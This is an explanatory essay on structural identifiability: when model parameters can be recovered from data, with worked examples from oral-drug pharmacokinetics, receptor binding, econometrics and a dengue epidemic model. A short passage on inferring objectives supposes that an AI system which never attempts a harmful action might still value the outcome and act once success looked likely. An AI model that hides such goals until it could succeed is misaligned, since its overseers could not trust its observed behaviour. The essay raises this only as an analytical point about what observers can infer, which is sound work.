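# Structural identifiability in pharmacology, systems biology and econometrics, and what it teaches about inferring objectives

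## What it means for a parameter to be recoverable from data

Structural identifiability is a property of a mathematical model and an experiment together. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data from the experiment would determine the values of its parameters (the unknown constants in its equations), assuming the model is true. The concept matters in pharmacokinetics, which follows drugs through the body, in systems biology, which models networks of interacting cells and molecules, and in econometrics, the statistical study of economic behaviour. Researchers in these fields fit models to learn about mechanisms they cannot observe directly. A parameter that is not identifiable stays unknown however much data of the same kind they collect.

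The simplest case of unrecoverable parameters involves two parameters and one measured quantity. Suppose that an experimenter can measure only *y*, and that *y* = *ab*. If *y* is 6, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fit the data, but so do 1 and 6, or 12 and one half. Repeating the measurement only gives 6 again. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, gives an example in which a quantity *x* shrinks over time at the rate *pqx*, so its whole decay curve depends on *p* and *q* only through their product. The same problem arises with subtraction. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, consider a random variable whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. We can estimate the difference from a large sample, but we need outside information, such as μ₂ = 3μ₁, to find either term.

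### Models as maps

In identifiability analysis, a model is a map from each possible parameter value to the data the experiment would produce or, if there is noise, to a probability distribution over data. The parameters are identifiable if this map is one-to-one, so that different parameter values always give different data or distributions. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition as its starting point. Two parameter values that give the same data or distribution are observationally equivalent, a term economists were using by 1950. According to *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020), statisticians broadly agree on the one-to-one definition for models with a fixed list of parameters, while econometrics, biological modelling and causal inference have each developed partial answers for other cases.

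The map depends on the experiment as much as on the equations. Changing the input, or measuring somewhere else, gives a different map for the same system. In *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability*, Jacquez and Greif (1985) object to the phrase "system identifiability" for this reason.

A parameter is globally identifiable if exactly one value fits the perfect data, and locally identifiable if a finite number of separate values fit. Alsammani gives an example of local identifiability, taken from earlier work by Hong and coauthors. A state *x* stays constant, and the experimenter measures both *x* and the quantity θ*x* + θ². If *x* is 1 and the second measurement is 6, θ could be either 2 or −3. A second run with *x* = 2 shows which is correct, because θ = 2 predicts a second measurement of 8 and θ = −3 predicts 3. In the product example, the values that fit form a continuous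 curve, so the parameters are not even locally identifiable.

Even when the data cannot determine *a* and *b* separately, they determine the product, so *ab* is an identifiable combination. In larger models such combinations are hard to guess. Meshkat and Shiu (2025), in *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models*, describe a system of three connected compartments with seven rate constants, in which the experimenter adds material to the first compartment and measures only that one. The data determine *a*₀₁ and three combinations of the other six constants: *a*₀₂ + *a*₀₃, *a*₁₃*a*₃₂*a*₂₁ and *a*₀₂*a*₀₃ − *a*₂₃*a*₃₂. Meshkat and Shiu then rewrite the model using only these four quantities as parameters, which makes it identifiable. The rewritten model is sufficient if nobody needs the individual values of the other six constants.

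Prior knowledge can also narrow the range of an unknown without determining its value, which is called partial identification. If *ab* = 6 and the experimenter knows that *a* lies between 1 and 2, then *b* lies between 3 and 6. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) defines the identified set as all the values that are observationally equivalent to the true one, and calls a parameter partially identified if the data rule out any values. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind into a method. Suppose that 80 percent of people answer a survey question and half of those say yes. Those who said yes make up 40 percent of the population, and the 20 percent who did not answer could all be yes or all be no, so the true share lies between 40 and 60 percent. A bigger survey with the same response rate does not shrink that interval. Assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents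 shrinks it to exactly 50 percent, but that precision comes from the assumption.

Structural identifiability assumes perfect data. A parameter is practically identifiable if finite, noisy data determine it to a useful precision. Preston and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function 1 + 1/θ, which is one-to-one for positive θ, so θ is structurally identifiable. But θ = 100 gives 1.01 and θ = 200 gives 1.005, and an instrument with an error of 0.1 will not separate them in any reasonable number of readings. More or better data can fix a practical failure, but a structural one requires a different experiment or a different assumption. Preston and colleagues add that poor knowledge of θ may do no harm while predictions barely depend on it, but that a parameter that did not matter in the original experiment can become critical when someone uses the model in a new setting.

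### The rank test

Nobody can compare every pair of parameter values in a model of realistic size, so the usual shortcut is a local test. It uses a matrix of the derivatives of each observable quantity with respect to each parameter, with one row per observable and one column per parameter. If this matrix has full column rank, every small change in the parameters changes at least one observable, so the parameters are locally identifiable. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2014) traces this condition in econometrics to Franklin Fisher in 1966 and Thomas Rothenberg in 1971.

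In the product example, the only observable is *ab*. Its derivative with respect to *a* is *b*, and its derivative with respect to *b* is *a*, so the matrix is the single row (*b*, *a*). It has two columns but rank one, so the test fails. The matrix also shows that moving the parameters in the direction (*a*, −*b*), for example by raising *a* one percent and lowering *b* one percent, leaves the output unchanged to first order, because *b* × *a* − *a* × *b* = 0.

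If *x* starts at a known level and decays at rate *ab*, measuring it at more times does not help separate *a* from *b*. Here *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^(−*abt*), and the row of derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* at time *t* is −*t* *x*(*t*) times (*b*, *a*). Every row is a multiple of (*b*, *a*), so even with a thousand sampling times the matrix has rank one.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved the statistical version. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters move. Under weak regularity conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that it has an inverse. For one measurement of *ab* with normally distributed error of variance σ², the information matrix is 1/σ² times

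| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*² | *ab* |
| *b* | *ab* | *a*² |

and its determinant is proportional to *a*²*b*² − (*ab*)², which is zero. One eigenvalue is (*a*² + *b*²)/σ², in the direction in which the product changes fastest. The other is zero, in the direction (*a*, −*b*). Preston and colleagues use these eigenvalues to connect the two kinds of identifiability: a zero eigenvalue means structural failure, and one that is positive but tiny means a parameter combination that is recoverable in principle and hopelessly imprecise in practice.

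A model can pass the test even when a distant parameter value fits the data equally well. In Alsammani's example with *x* = 1, the derivative of θ + θ² is nonzero at θ = 2 (it equals 5), but θ = −3 gives the same value of θ + θ². A model can also fail the test at a point and still be identifiable. If the observable is θ³, its derivative is zero at θ = 0, although θ³ determines θ uniquely. Rothenberg's theorem excludes such points by requiring the information matrix to have constant rank nearby, a condition set out in the online notes *Rothenberg (1971)*. This exclusion matters little in practice because, as Dufour and Hsiao point out, an estimator at such a point behaves in finite samples much as it would in an unidentified model.

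### Repairing the product

The product example illustrates all the remedies these fields use. One is to take an extra measurement. If the experimenter can also measure *a*, the matrix gains the row (1, 0) and its determinant becomes −*a*, so the test succeeds unless *a* is zero. If *a* is zero, the output is zero whatever the value of *b*. Alsammani's definitions require identifiability at almost every parameter value, rather than at every value, because of exceptions like this.

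A second remedy is normalization, which means assuming *a* = 1 and solving for *b*. This is harmless if only the product matters, but if *b* itself matters, its estimate is only as accurate as the assumption that *a* = 1.

The third is an experimental perturbation. If we raise *a* by a known amount *d* and measure again, the output changes from *ab* to (*a* + *d*)*b*. Dividing the difference by *d* gives *b*. If *d* is 1 and the readings are 6 and 9, *b* is 3 and *a* is 2. The calculation depends on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a given variable affects one part of the system and has no direct effect on another. Here, the intervention must change *a* but not *b*. We cannot check this from the two readings, because a change in *b* would also alter the second reading.

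Modellers tend to choose remedies that need no new experiment. In the epidemiological studies that Meshkat and Shiu review, researchers often made a model identifiable by treating some parameters or starting values as known. This is reasonable when the values come from other evidence. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) had already warned against specifying a model just to make the quantities of interest identifiable. They thought prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and perhaps simplicity, should determine the model instead.

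### Two meanings of "structural"

Biologists take the term structural identifiability from Bellman and Åström's *On Structural Identifiability* (1970). Bellman and Åström asked how much an investigator can learn about a system's internal structure by measuring its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. They had compartmental models particularly in mind. In this tradition, "structural" means following from the model's equations and measurement scheme rather than from the quality of the data.

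Economists had reached the same mathematics two decades earlier. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), Tjalling Koopmans of the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago, separated the problem of finite samples from the problem that remains when the investigator knows the exact probability distribution of the data. He gave counting and rank conditions for solving the second problem in systems of linear equations. Koopmans and Reiersol then presented identification as a general problem of science, with examples from psychology as well as economics.

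Koopmans also asked why anyone should want the parameters. If the aim is prediction and nothing about the system changes, the distribution of the data is enough. The parameters become necessary when the system does change, for instance when a government wants to know the effect of new income tax rates before introducing them. The economist then has to change the part of the old system that the tax affects and work out the new distribution. This only works if the parts involved are identifiable and the remaining parts stay as they were. Economists therefore call a parameter structural if it stays the same when the environment or government policy changes. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts forecasting the effects of policies never tried before among the main purposes of this work.

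The two senses can apply to different quantities, even when the output is just the product *ab*. Suppose that *ab* = 6 and that a new government policy will raise *a* by 1 and leave *b* unchanged. The data identify the product, which the policy will change, but not *b*, which will stay the same. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the new output is 9, and if *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, it is 12. If the policy instead doubled *a*, the output would be 12 in both cases, and knowing the product would be enough to predict it. So how much an investigator needs to identify depends on the counterfactual, the prediction about unobserved conditions.

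It is doubtful that any parameter is structural in the economists' sense, though this is an empirical question. Rust, who is sympathetic to the Cowles tradition, concedes in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no parameters that stay fixed under every change of policy. It is easier to defend the claim that a parameter stays fixed under a particular class of changes.

### From behaviour to objectives

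The unknown can also be what somebody wants. An observer usually sees only behaviour and wants to know the objective behind it. People have long faced this problem with other people, and it has become a practical one in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the objectives people intend.

The formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act well over time. A delivery robot's state is its situation at a given moment, such as its location and battery charge. An action is something it can do in that state, such as driving on or recharging. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action and represents the robot's objective. A discount factor, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. A policy gives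 the probability of each action in each state.

Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that engineers usually take the reward function as given and look for a good policy, while economists focus on recovering preferences from data. Engineers sometimes work in the economists' direction too, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, and they call this inverse reinforcement learning. Econometricians call their method for sequences of choices dynamic discrete choice.

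When inferring an agent's objectives, the parameter is the reward function, the perfect data are the agent's exact policy, and the map between them is a behavioural model, an assumption about how objectives and beliefs turn into choices. The map is not one-to-one even for a flawless planner, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Beliefs add another ambiguity, because a choice may reveal only the product of a belief and a value. Someone who cares only about average outcomes will pay up to *ab* to insure against a loss, where *a* is the probability they give it and *b* is how much it would hurt. A maximum price of 100 fits both a 2 percent chance of losing 5,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000. If two buyers with these beliefs learn that the true chance is 3 percent, the first will pay up to 150 and the second up to 300. Overseers face a similar ambiguity when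 an AI system never attempts some harmful action. The system may place no value on the result, or it may value the result but expect the attempt to fail, and its behaviour would differ between the two cases only once the attempt looked likely to succeed.

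## A drug taken by mouth: two sets of rates, one blood curve

When someone swallows a tablet, two accounts of what the body does with the drug can fit the blood measurements exactly. The drug passes from the gut into the blood, and the body then removes it, mainly through the liver and kidneys. Pharmacologists want to learn how quickly the drug enters the blood, how quickly it leaves, and how much of the dose reaches it, but they usually measure only the blood.

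White, Rottschäfer and Bridge (2023), in *Classical structural identifiability methodology applied to low-dimensional dynamic systems in receptor theory*, use the standard model of this process to introduce identifiability to pharmacologists. Let *b* be the amount of drug still waiting to enter the blood and *c* the amount in the blood. The absorption rate *k*ₐ sets what fraction of *b* crosses over per hour, and the elimination rate *k*ₑ sets what fraction of *c* the body removes per hour. The bioavailability *F* is the fraction of the dose *D* that reaches the blood at all. The equations are

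d*b*/d*t* = −*k*ₐ*b*, starting from *b* = *FD*

d*c*/d*t* = *k*ₐ*b* − *k*ₑ*c*, starting from *c* = 0

and the solution for the blood is

*c*(*t*) = *D* × *Fk*ₐ/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ) × (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*)).

If we exchange the two rates, the bracket and *k*ₐ − *k*ₑ both change sign, so the changes cancel. The exchange otherwise affects only the product *Fk*ₐ, which we can hold constant by multiplying *F* by the original value of *k*ₐ/*k*ₑ. White and colleagues give a numerical example with a dose of 500 units. In the table, we take their rates as hourly and add some quantities that follow from them.

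| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate *k*ₐ | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Elimination rate *k*ₑ | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Bioavailability *F* | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| *F* × *k*ₐ | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| *F* ÷ *k*ₑ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Elimination half-life | 2.8 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Left in the blood 4 hours after injecting 500 units | 184 | 30 |

With either set, the amount in the blood peaks at about 99 units after 2.3 hours. The products and ratios in the middle of the table must agree because they correspond to visible features of the curve. *DFk*ₐ is its initial slope, 122.5 units per hour, and *DF*/*k*ₑ is the total area under it, 700. The amount in the gut, which nobody measures, does differ, starting at 175 units in set 1 and 490 in set 2.

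### Where the two sets disagree

Either set correctly predicts the blood curve after another tablet, or after two tablets at once. *Pitfalls in Pharmacokinetic Multicompartment Analysis* (Liang and Derendorf, 1998) found the same pattern in a model with an extra tissue compartment. Errors in the estimated parameters did not matter for predicting blood levels over the same time span, but they could cause wrong predictions about anything else.

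The half-life is one such quantity, and the effect of an injection is another. If kidney disease halves *k*ₑ, both sets predict that the area under the curve will double to 1,400, but set 1 predicts 10.6 units in the blood 24 hours after the tablet and set 2 predicts 2.8. Either set can therefore be used to predict the patient's total exposure, but predicting when the drug will be gone requires knowing which set is right.

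Pharmacologists call it flip-flop kinetics when absorption is slower than elimination, as in set 2. The tail of a blood curve falls at the slower of the two rates. For an ordinary tablet that is usually the elimination rate, but under flip-flop kinetics it is the absorption rate, and the drug lingers because the body is still absorbing it. Eke (2026), in *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology*, warns that a model can fit the data well and still attribute the tail to the wrong process. A doctor who then uses the supposed elimination half-life to calculate a washout interval, the wait for a drug to clear, may get it wrong. Eke's main examples are cabotegravir and rilpivirine, HIV drugs that seep out of an injection site in the muscle for weeks or months. Low concentrations in the long tail can allow the virus to develop resistance.

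### The transfer function method

Few models are simple enough to solve and inspect this way. For linear models, Bellman and Åström's 1970 paper proposed the transfer function method, which finds the identifiable combinations without solving the differential equations. It relies on the Laplace transform, which replaces a function of time with a function of a new variable *s*. For a quantity that starts at zero, taking the derivative becomes multiplying by *s*, so the differential equations become algebraic equations.

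White and colleagues demonstrate the method on a ligand, a molecule that binds to receptors on cells. The experimenter holds the ligand at a known concentration *A* and measures *y*, the concentration of receptors with ligand attached. There are three unknowns: the association rate *k*₊, the dissociation rate *k*₋ and the total receptor concentration *R*. Free receptors number *R* − *y*, because every receptor is either free or bound, so

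*y*′ = *k*₊*A*(*R* − *y*) − *k*₋*y* = *k*₊*AR* − (*k*₊*A* + *k*₋)*y*.

The term *k*₊*AR* acts as a constant input that switches on when the experimenter adds the ligand. We can write it as *k*₊*AR* × *u*, with *u* = 1. Taking the Laplace transform gives *sY* = *k*₊*AR* × *U* − (*k*₊*A* + *k*₋)*Y*, where capital letters stand for the transformed quantities. Solving for the ratio of output to input gives the transfer function:

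*Y*/*U* = *k*₊*AR* / (*s* + *k*₊*A* + *k*₋).

Two sets of parameters produce the same output exactly when this fraction has the same coefficients for both. The coefficients are *k*₊*AR* in the numerator and *k*₊*A* + *k*₋ in the denominator. Since *A* is known, the identifiable combinations are *k*₊*R* and *k*₊*A* + *k*₋. The last step is to solve for the other sets of values that give the same two numbers. There are infinitely many, and none of the three unknowns is identifiable by itself.

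Sets of rates that give the same binding curve can differ greatly. With *A* at 10⁻⁸ molar, White and colleagues list one set in which *k*₋ is 0.12 per second and another in which it is 0.00001 per second. A ligand molecule stays on its receptor for about 8 seconds on average in the first set and for more than a day in the second.

Measuring binding at a second ligand concentration determines all three unknowns. The binding curve approaches its plateau at the rate *k*₊*A* + *k*₋, which is linear in *A* with slope *k*₊ and intercept *k*₋. Two concentrations therefore give both constants, and dividing *k*₊*R* by *k*₊ gives *R*. Doubling *A* raises the rate from about 0.123 to 0.127 in the first set and to 0.246 in the second. The calculation relies on the exclusion restriction that changing the concentration does not change *k*₊, *k*₋ or *R*.

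Washing away the free ligand also works. No new binding can then occur, so the bound amount decays at the rate *k*₋. The original curve then determines the other two unknowns.

Whether the parameters can be identified also depends on which condition the experimenter varies. White and colleagues analyse a standard experiment in which a labelled and an unlabelled ligand compete for the same receptors and only the labelled one is measured. Using two concentrations of the unlabelled ligand identifies all five parameters, but using two concentrations of the labelled one leaves two candidate solutions. One of these can be ruled out if the unlabelled ligand actually dissociates faster than the labelled one, because it then contains a negative rate. Earlier work had shown that the unlabelled ligand dissociates faster exactly when the labelled ligand's curve rises without a peak, so a curve with no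 peak leaves only one possible solution.

No such clue exists for the oral drug. Its transfer function is

*Fk*ₐ / (*s*² + (*k*ₐ + *k*ₑ)*s* + *k*ₐ*k*ₑ),

which has three coefficients for three unknowns. In the example the rates have a sum of 0.95 and a product of 0.175, so they are the two roots of *z*² − 0.95*z* + 0.175 = 0. The roots are 0.7 and 0.25, but the equation does not determine which is the absorption rate. The model is locally identifiable and not globally identifiable. It therefore passes the rank test: the matrix of derivatives of the three coefficients has determinant *k*ₐ(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ), which is zero only when *k*ₐ is zero or the two rates coincide.

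### Choosing between the two sets

The most direct remedy is to inject the drug into a vein, which bypasses absorption, so the amount in the blood falls as e^(−*k*ₑ*t*). Comparing the areas under the oral and intravenous curves also gives *F*. This assumes that the body eliminates the drug at the same rate both times.

Measuring the drug in the urine can replace the injection. If the kidneys remove the drug unchanged and nothing else removes it, it appears in the urine at the rate *k*ₑ*c*. Dividing that rate by *c*, the amount in the blood, gives *k*ₑ. The total amount recovered from the urine would be 175 units under set 1 and 490 under set 2.

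Another option is to give the drug by mouth in a different formulation. Suppose the tablet gives the rates 0.7 and 0.25, and a slow-release capsule gives 0.25 and 0.1. If the capsule changes only absorption, the shared rate, 0.25, is elimination. Cheung, Yates and colleagues generalise this strategy in *Structural identifiability of parallel pharmacokinetic experiments as constrained systems*. They analyse several experiments as one system in which some rates change and others stay the same, and find that this often determines the parameters uniquely when the separate experiments do not.

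A known bound can sometimes rule out the swapped solution. *F* is a fraction, so it should not exceed 1. In White and colleagues' example both values are below 1, though only just, so the bound excludes neither. If the true *F* in set 1 were 0.5, the swapped solution would need an *F* of 0.5 × 0.7/0.25 = 1.4, which is impossible. The bound excludes the swapped solution whenever the true *F* is greater than *k*ₑ/*k*ₐ. It is a little less secure in practice. *An Explanation of Why Dose-Corrected Area Under the Curve for Alternate Administration* (2024) argues that exposure can be higher after other routes than after an intravenous dose, which would push the measured *F* above 1.

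The bound also requires the amount of drug in the blood, but a blood sample gives a concentration. To convert one to the other, pharmacologists need the volume of distribution *V*, the volume the drug would fill if it were everywhere as concentrated as in the blood. If *V* is also unknown, a change in *V* can offset the swap of the two rates while *F* stays the same. For example, *k*ₐ = 0.7, *k*ₑ = 0.25 and *V* = 28 litres give the same blood curve as *k*ₐ = 0.25, *k*ₑ = 0.7 and *V* = 10 litres. Because *F* is the same in both cases, no bound on *F* can distinguish them.

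Kuan, Wright and Duffull, in *Rethinking flip-flop pharmacokinetics*, write the ambiguity in this second form and point out that the clearance, *k*ₑ × *V*, is the same in both solutions. In this example it is 7 litres per hour. Clearance determines total exposure, so the ambiguity does no harm when only total exposure matters.

### When the usual order of the rates fails

The simplest remedy is to assume that absorption is faster than elimination. This is reasonable for many ordinary tablets but wrong for slow-release products, which are designed to be absorbed slowly. Whether it holds can also vary between patients taking the same drug.

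The gut absorbs metformin, a diabetes drug, slowly, and healthy kidneys remove it quickly, so elimination is usually faster than absorption. Kidney failure can reverse the order. If *k*ₐ is 0.25 and *k*ₑ is 0.7 in a healthy patient, and only the kidneys remove the drug, then losing three quarters of kidney function lowers *k*ₑ to 0.175, below *k*ₐ. Any fixed assumption about which rate is larger will then be wrong for some patients.

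Kuan and colleagues studied this with 426 blood concentrations from 55 people whose kidney function ranged from severely impaired to normal. They tried to estimate the level of kidney function at which the order reverses, but the data were insufficient, so they chose the level on theoretical grounds. They then forced each person's rates into the order implied by that level. This makes the estimates stable, but their order is no evidence that the chosen level is right, because it was imposed.

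Leaving the rates unconstrained also had a drawback. If the model did not already include the effect of kidney function on elimination, the analysis found a relationship between kidney function and the *absorption* rate. Kuan and colleagues believe this relationship is spurious. It would arise if the fitting procedure had swapped the two rates in some patients, because a real effect on elimination would then look like an effect on absorption.

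Three of the 55 people had also received metformin intravenously. With both kinds of data, the rates came out in the expected order without any constraint. Kuan and colleagues conclude that intravenous data from a few people can resolve the ambiguity for everyone. That seems plausible when patients resemble one another, but it depends on the model that links them, especially if the order differs between patients.

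When modellers take a rate from another route of administration, they still have to assume which rate is faster for that route. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir* (2026) covers an HIV-prevention drug whose injected form has flip-flop kinetics. The modellers fixed the elimination rate at the value they had read from the tail of the oral curve. That value is correct only if the oral form is absorbed faster than the body eliminates it. They calculated the oral absorption rate from the time of the peak, (ln *k*ₐ − ln *k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ), which stays the same when the two rates are swapped.

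One remedy Eke lists is to take more samples early and late in the curve. This helps to estimate the two rates precisely, but in the simple model even a perfect curve doesn't show which rate is which.

### Extra inputs, extra outputs and repeated experiments

*Identifiable Pharmacokinetic Models* (Godfrey, Jones and Brown, 1980) examines the role of extra inputs and measurements. Giving the drug at another site (an extra input) or measuring it at another site (an extra output) adds a transfer function, which helps if its coefficients depend on the unknowns in a new way. For the oral drug, an injection adds 1/(*s* + *k*ₑ), which contains only *k*ₑ. Measuring the drug in the gut would add *F*/(*s* + *k*ₐ), which gives both *F* and *k*ₐ.

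Later work connects identifiability to the layout of the compartments. Suppose a drug moves back and forth between blood and tissue, and the experimenter injects it into the blood and takes samples from the blood. If the body removes the drug only from the blood, the model has three rates and three coefficients, and all the rates are globally identifiable. If the tissue also breaks the drug down, the model has four rates but still three coefficients, which are too few to determine all the rates. Meshkat and Shiu give the general rule that a network with two-way flow, no loops, one input and one output is locally identifiable exactly when it has at most one exit from the system and its input and output are in the same compartment or adjacent ones.

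*Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (Meshkat, Sullivant and Eisenberg, 2014) gives a larger example. Its three-compartment model has an exit from every compartment and seven rates in all, but an experiment on the first compartment gives only five coefficients. The paper proves that models of this type become locally identifiable once only one exit remains. To remove an exit, a modeller needs biological evidence that the drug does not leave that way.

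The oral drug's ambiguity can return when a different compartment is measured. Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2019), in *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models*, work through a two-compartment model in which the experimenter adds material to the first compartment and measures only the second. The data then determine two values for the rate of loss from the first compartment and the rate of return from the second, but not which value belongs to which rate. They also prove that for linear models with one output, the coefficients determine all the identifiable combinations and nothing more, which justifies reading those combinations off the coefficients as above.

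Ovchinnikov, Pillay and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-experiment parameter identifiability of ODEs and model theory*, consider repeated runs of an experiment that share parameters but differ in inputs and starting conditions. They report that further runs identify nothing new for linear models with one output. Giving more, larger or more frequent tablets therefore cannot reveal which of the oral drug's rates is which.

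The second ligand concentration worked because it changed a rate, *k*₊*A*, inside the system. In a nonlinear example from the same paper, a second run also works by changing a rate. The measured quantity *y* obeys *y*′ = *xy* + *μ*₁*x* + *μ*₂, where *x* is an unknown constant that differs from run to run. One run determines *x* and the sum *μ*₁*x* + *μ*₂, but neither *μ*₁ nor *μ*₂. If a run with *x* = 1 gives a sum of 5 and a run with *x* = 3 gives 9, then *μ*₁ is 2 and *μ*₂ is 3.

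Ovchinnikov and colleagues prove a limit on how many runs can be useful. For a model with *n* parameters, anything that repeated runs can make locally identifiable becomes so within *n* runs. Anything they can make globally identifiable requires at most one more run than the number needed for local identifiability. Their algorithm finds that number for a given model by adding runs until the count of undetermined independent parameter directions stops falling.

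The answer is often far below *n*. They applied the algorithm to models inspired by ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through cell membranes. In ion-channel experiments, researchers hold the voltage constant during each run and change it between runs, which changes the rates. For a ring of fifteen compartments with thirty parameters, three runs provide as much local identifiability as any number of runs can. Global identifiability takes three or four runs.

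These results assume that the parameters stay fixed between runs, which is easier to arrange in a dish of cells than in a patient whose kidneys are failing. The same assumption matters when an observer watches one agent in two environments.

### Why the equations deserve some trust

The oral model is ambiguous in its parameter values, but there are good reasons to accept the form of its equations. They account for all of the drug, since whatever leaves the gut compartment enters the blood and elimination is the only way out. Adding the two equations shows this, giving d(*b* + *c*)/d*t* = −*k*ₑ*c*. The compartments also correspond to places where an experimenter can put the drug or look for it. Meshkat and colleagues date the use of such models in pharmacokinetics to 1924, so researchers have had plenty of time to find where they fail.

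Treating each rate as proportional to the amount present is an approximation that does not follow from conservation of mass. It fails when, for instance, a drug saturates the enzymes that remove it. The modeller also chooses the number of compartments. Hof and Bridge (2021), in *Exact solutions and equi-dosing regimen regions for multi-dose pharmacokinetics models*, add one intermediate stage between the dose and the absorption compartment. The elimination rate is then identifiable, but the rates of the two steps before the blood can be exchanged without changing the blood curve. Knowing *F* does not help, because this exchange leaves *F* unchanged. With two or more intermediate stages that share a single transit rate, the ambiguity disappears.

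These are refinements of a structure that nobody seriously disputes, but in systems biology the precise model is often unknown. Meshkat and Shiu make this point, though they call structural identifiability "in some sense, a solved problem" for a given model of moderate size, since software can test it. They cite Haus, Rengstig and Thorsen, who tested more than 3,000 variants of biomolecular reaction networks because it was unclear which interactions to include.

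## A dengue epidemic: when a model passes the test and still misleads

In 2010 Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, had an epidemic of dengue, a viral disease that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry from person to person. The epidemic lasted 32 weeks and had one main peak. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (Kao and Eisenberg, 2018) fitted a standard epidemic model to the weekly case counts. The model passes the tests for structural identifiability, but two sets of parameters that fit the counts about equally well give opposite predictions about whether killing mosquito larvae would have stopped the epidemic.

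The model has eight compartments. People are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. Adult female mosquitoes go through the first three of these states but never recover. The last compartment holds immature mosquitoes, which we call larvae for short. Infectious mosquitoes infect people at rate *β*ₘ, and infectious people infect mosquitoes at rate *β*ₕ.

As first written, this model is structurally unidentifiable. Nobody knows what fraction of cases the hospitals reported or how many people were at risk, and a population ten times as large, with a tenth of the reporting fraction and ten times the value of *β*ₘ, produces the same reported cases. Kao and Eisenberg solved this by rescaling the model, measuring each human compartment as a fraction of the population and the larvae as a fraction of the most that the breeding sites can hold. The reporting fraction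 and the population at risk then appear only as a product, which the data can determine. With incubation and recovery rates taken from earlier studies, six unknowns remained: the two transmission rates, the egg-laying rate, the loss rate of larvae, the death rate of adult mosquitoes and the reporting product.

### Testing a nonlinear model

The transfer function method does not work here, because new infections depend on the product of two changing quantities. The two main tests for nonlinear models are easier to follow on a smaller epidemic model. Let *S* be the number of susceptible people and *I* the number of infectious people, with transmission rate *β* and recovery rate *γ*:

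*S*′ = −*βSI*

*I*′ = *βSI* − *γI*

Health officials record *y* = *kI*, where *k* is an unknown reporting fraction.

Differential algebra eliminates the variables that nobody observes. Dividing the second equation by *I* gives *I*′/*I* = *βS* − *γ*. Since *y* is proportional to *I*, *y*′/*y* also equals *βS* − *γ*. Differentiating once more gives (*y*′/*y*)′ = *βS*′ = −*β* × *βSI*. The second equation also says that *βSI* is *I*′ + *γI*, which is (*y*′ + *γy*)/*k*. Substituting this leaves an equation in *y* alone:

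(*y*′/*y*)′ = −(*β*/*k*)*y*′ − (*βγ*/*k*)*y*.

Modellers call this the input-output equation. Perfect data determine its two coefficients, *β*/*k* and *βγ*/*k*, and dividing the second by the first gives *γ*. But *β* and *k* appear only as a ratio, so neither is identifiable. Suppose *γ* is 0.25 per day in two towns. The first has 1,000 susceptible and 200 infectious people, a reporting fraction of one half and a *β* of 0.0005. The second has 2,000 susceptible and 400 infectious people, a reporting fraction of one quarter and a *β* of 0.00025. Both have 100 recorded cases, and their records will match on every later day.

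The data do determine *βS*, since it equals *y*′/*y* + *γ*. They therefore determine the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Here it equals *βS*/*γ* at the start of the epidemic, which is 2 in both towns. Alsammani cites a proof by Pant and coauthors that this number is identifiable in a range of epidemic models whose individual parameters are not.

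The other test applies the rank condition to repeated time derivatives of the output. At any instant, a perfect curve gives the value of *y*, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. Each is a formula in five unknowns: *β*, *γ*, *k* and the current values of *S* and *I*. The test builds a matrix with one row for each time derivative and one column for each unknown. In this model the rank never exceeds four, however many rows we add. Writing *r* for *βS* shows why:

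*y*′ = (*r* − *γ*)*y*

*r*′ = −(*β*/*k*)*ry*

These equations contain only *γ*, *β*/*k*, *y* and *r*, so differentiating them never introduces a fifth combination. Raising *β* and *k* by one percent while lowering *S* and *I* by one percent changes none of the four. If the officials know *k*, four unknowns remain and the matrix has full rank at almost every parameter value. They could calculate *k* from a single day's record and a survey that found the true number of infectious people that day.

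### What the software can and cannot settle

Few people do this algebra by hand for larger models. Alsammani's tutorial uses StructuralIdentifiability.jl, a free package for the Julia programming language. The package runs the rank test at randomly chosen values, then uses differential algebra to find which parameters are globally identifiable. It can also list the identifiable combinations. Because the algorithms use random numbers, the user sets an acceptable probability of error. Older programs include DAISY and COMBOS, which also use differential algebra, and STRIKE-GOLDD, which uses the rank test.

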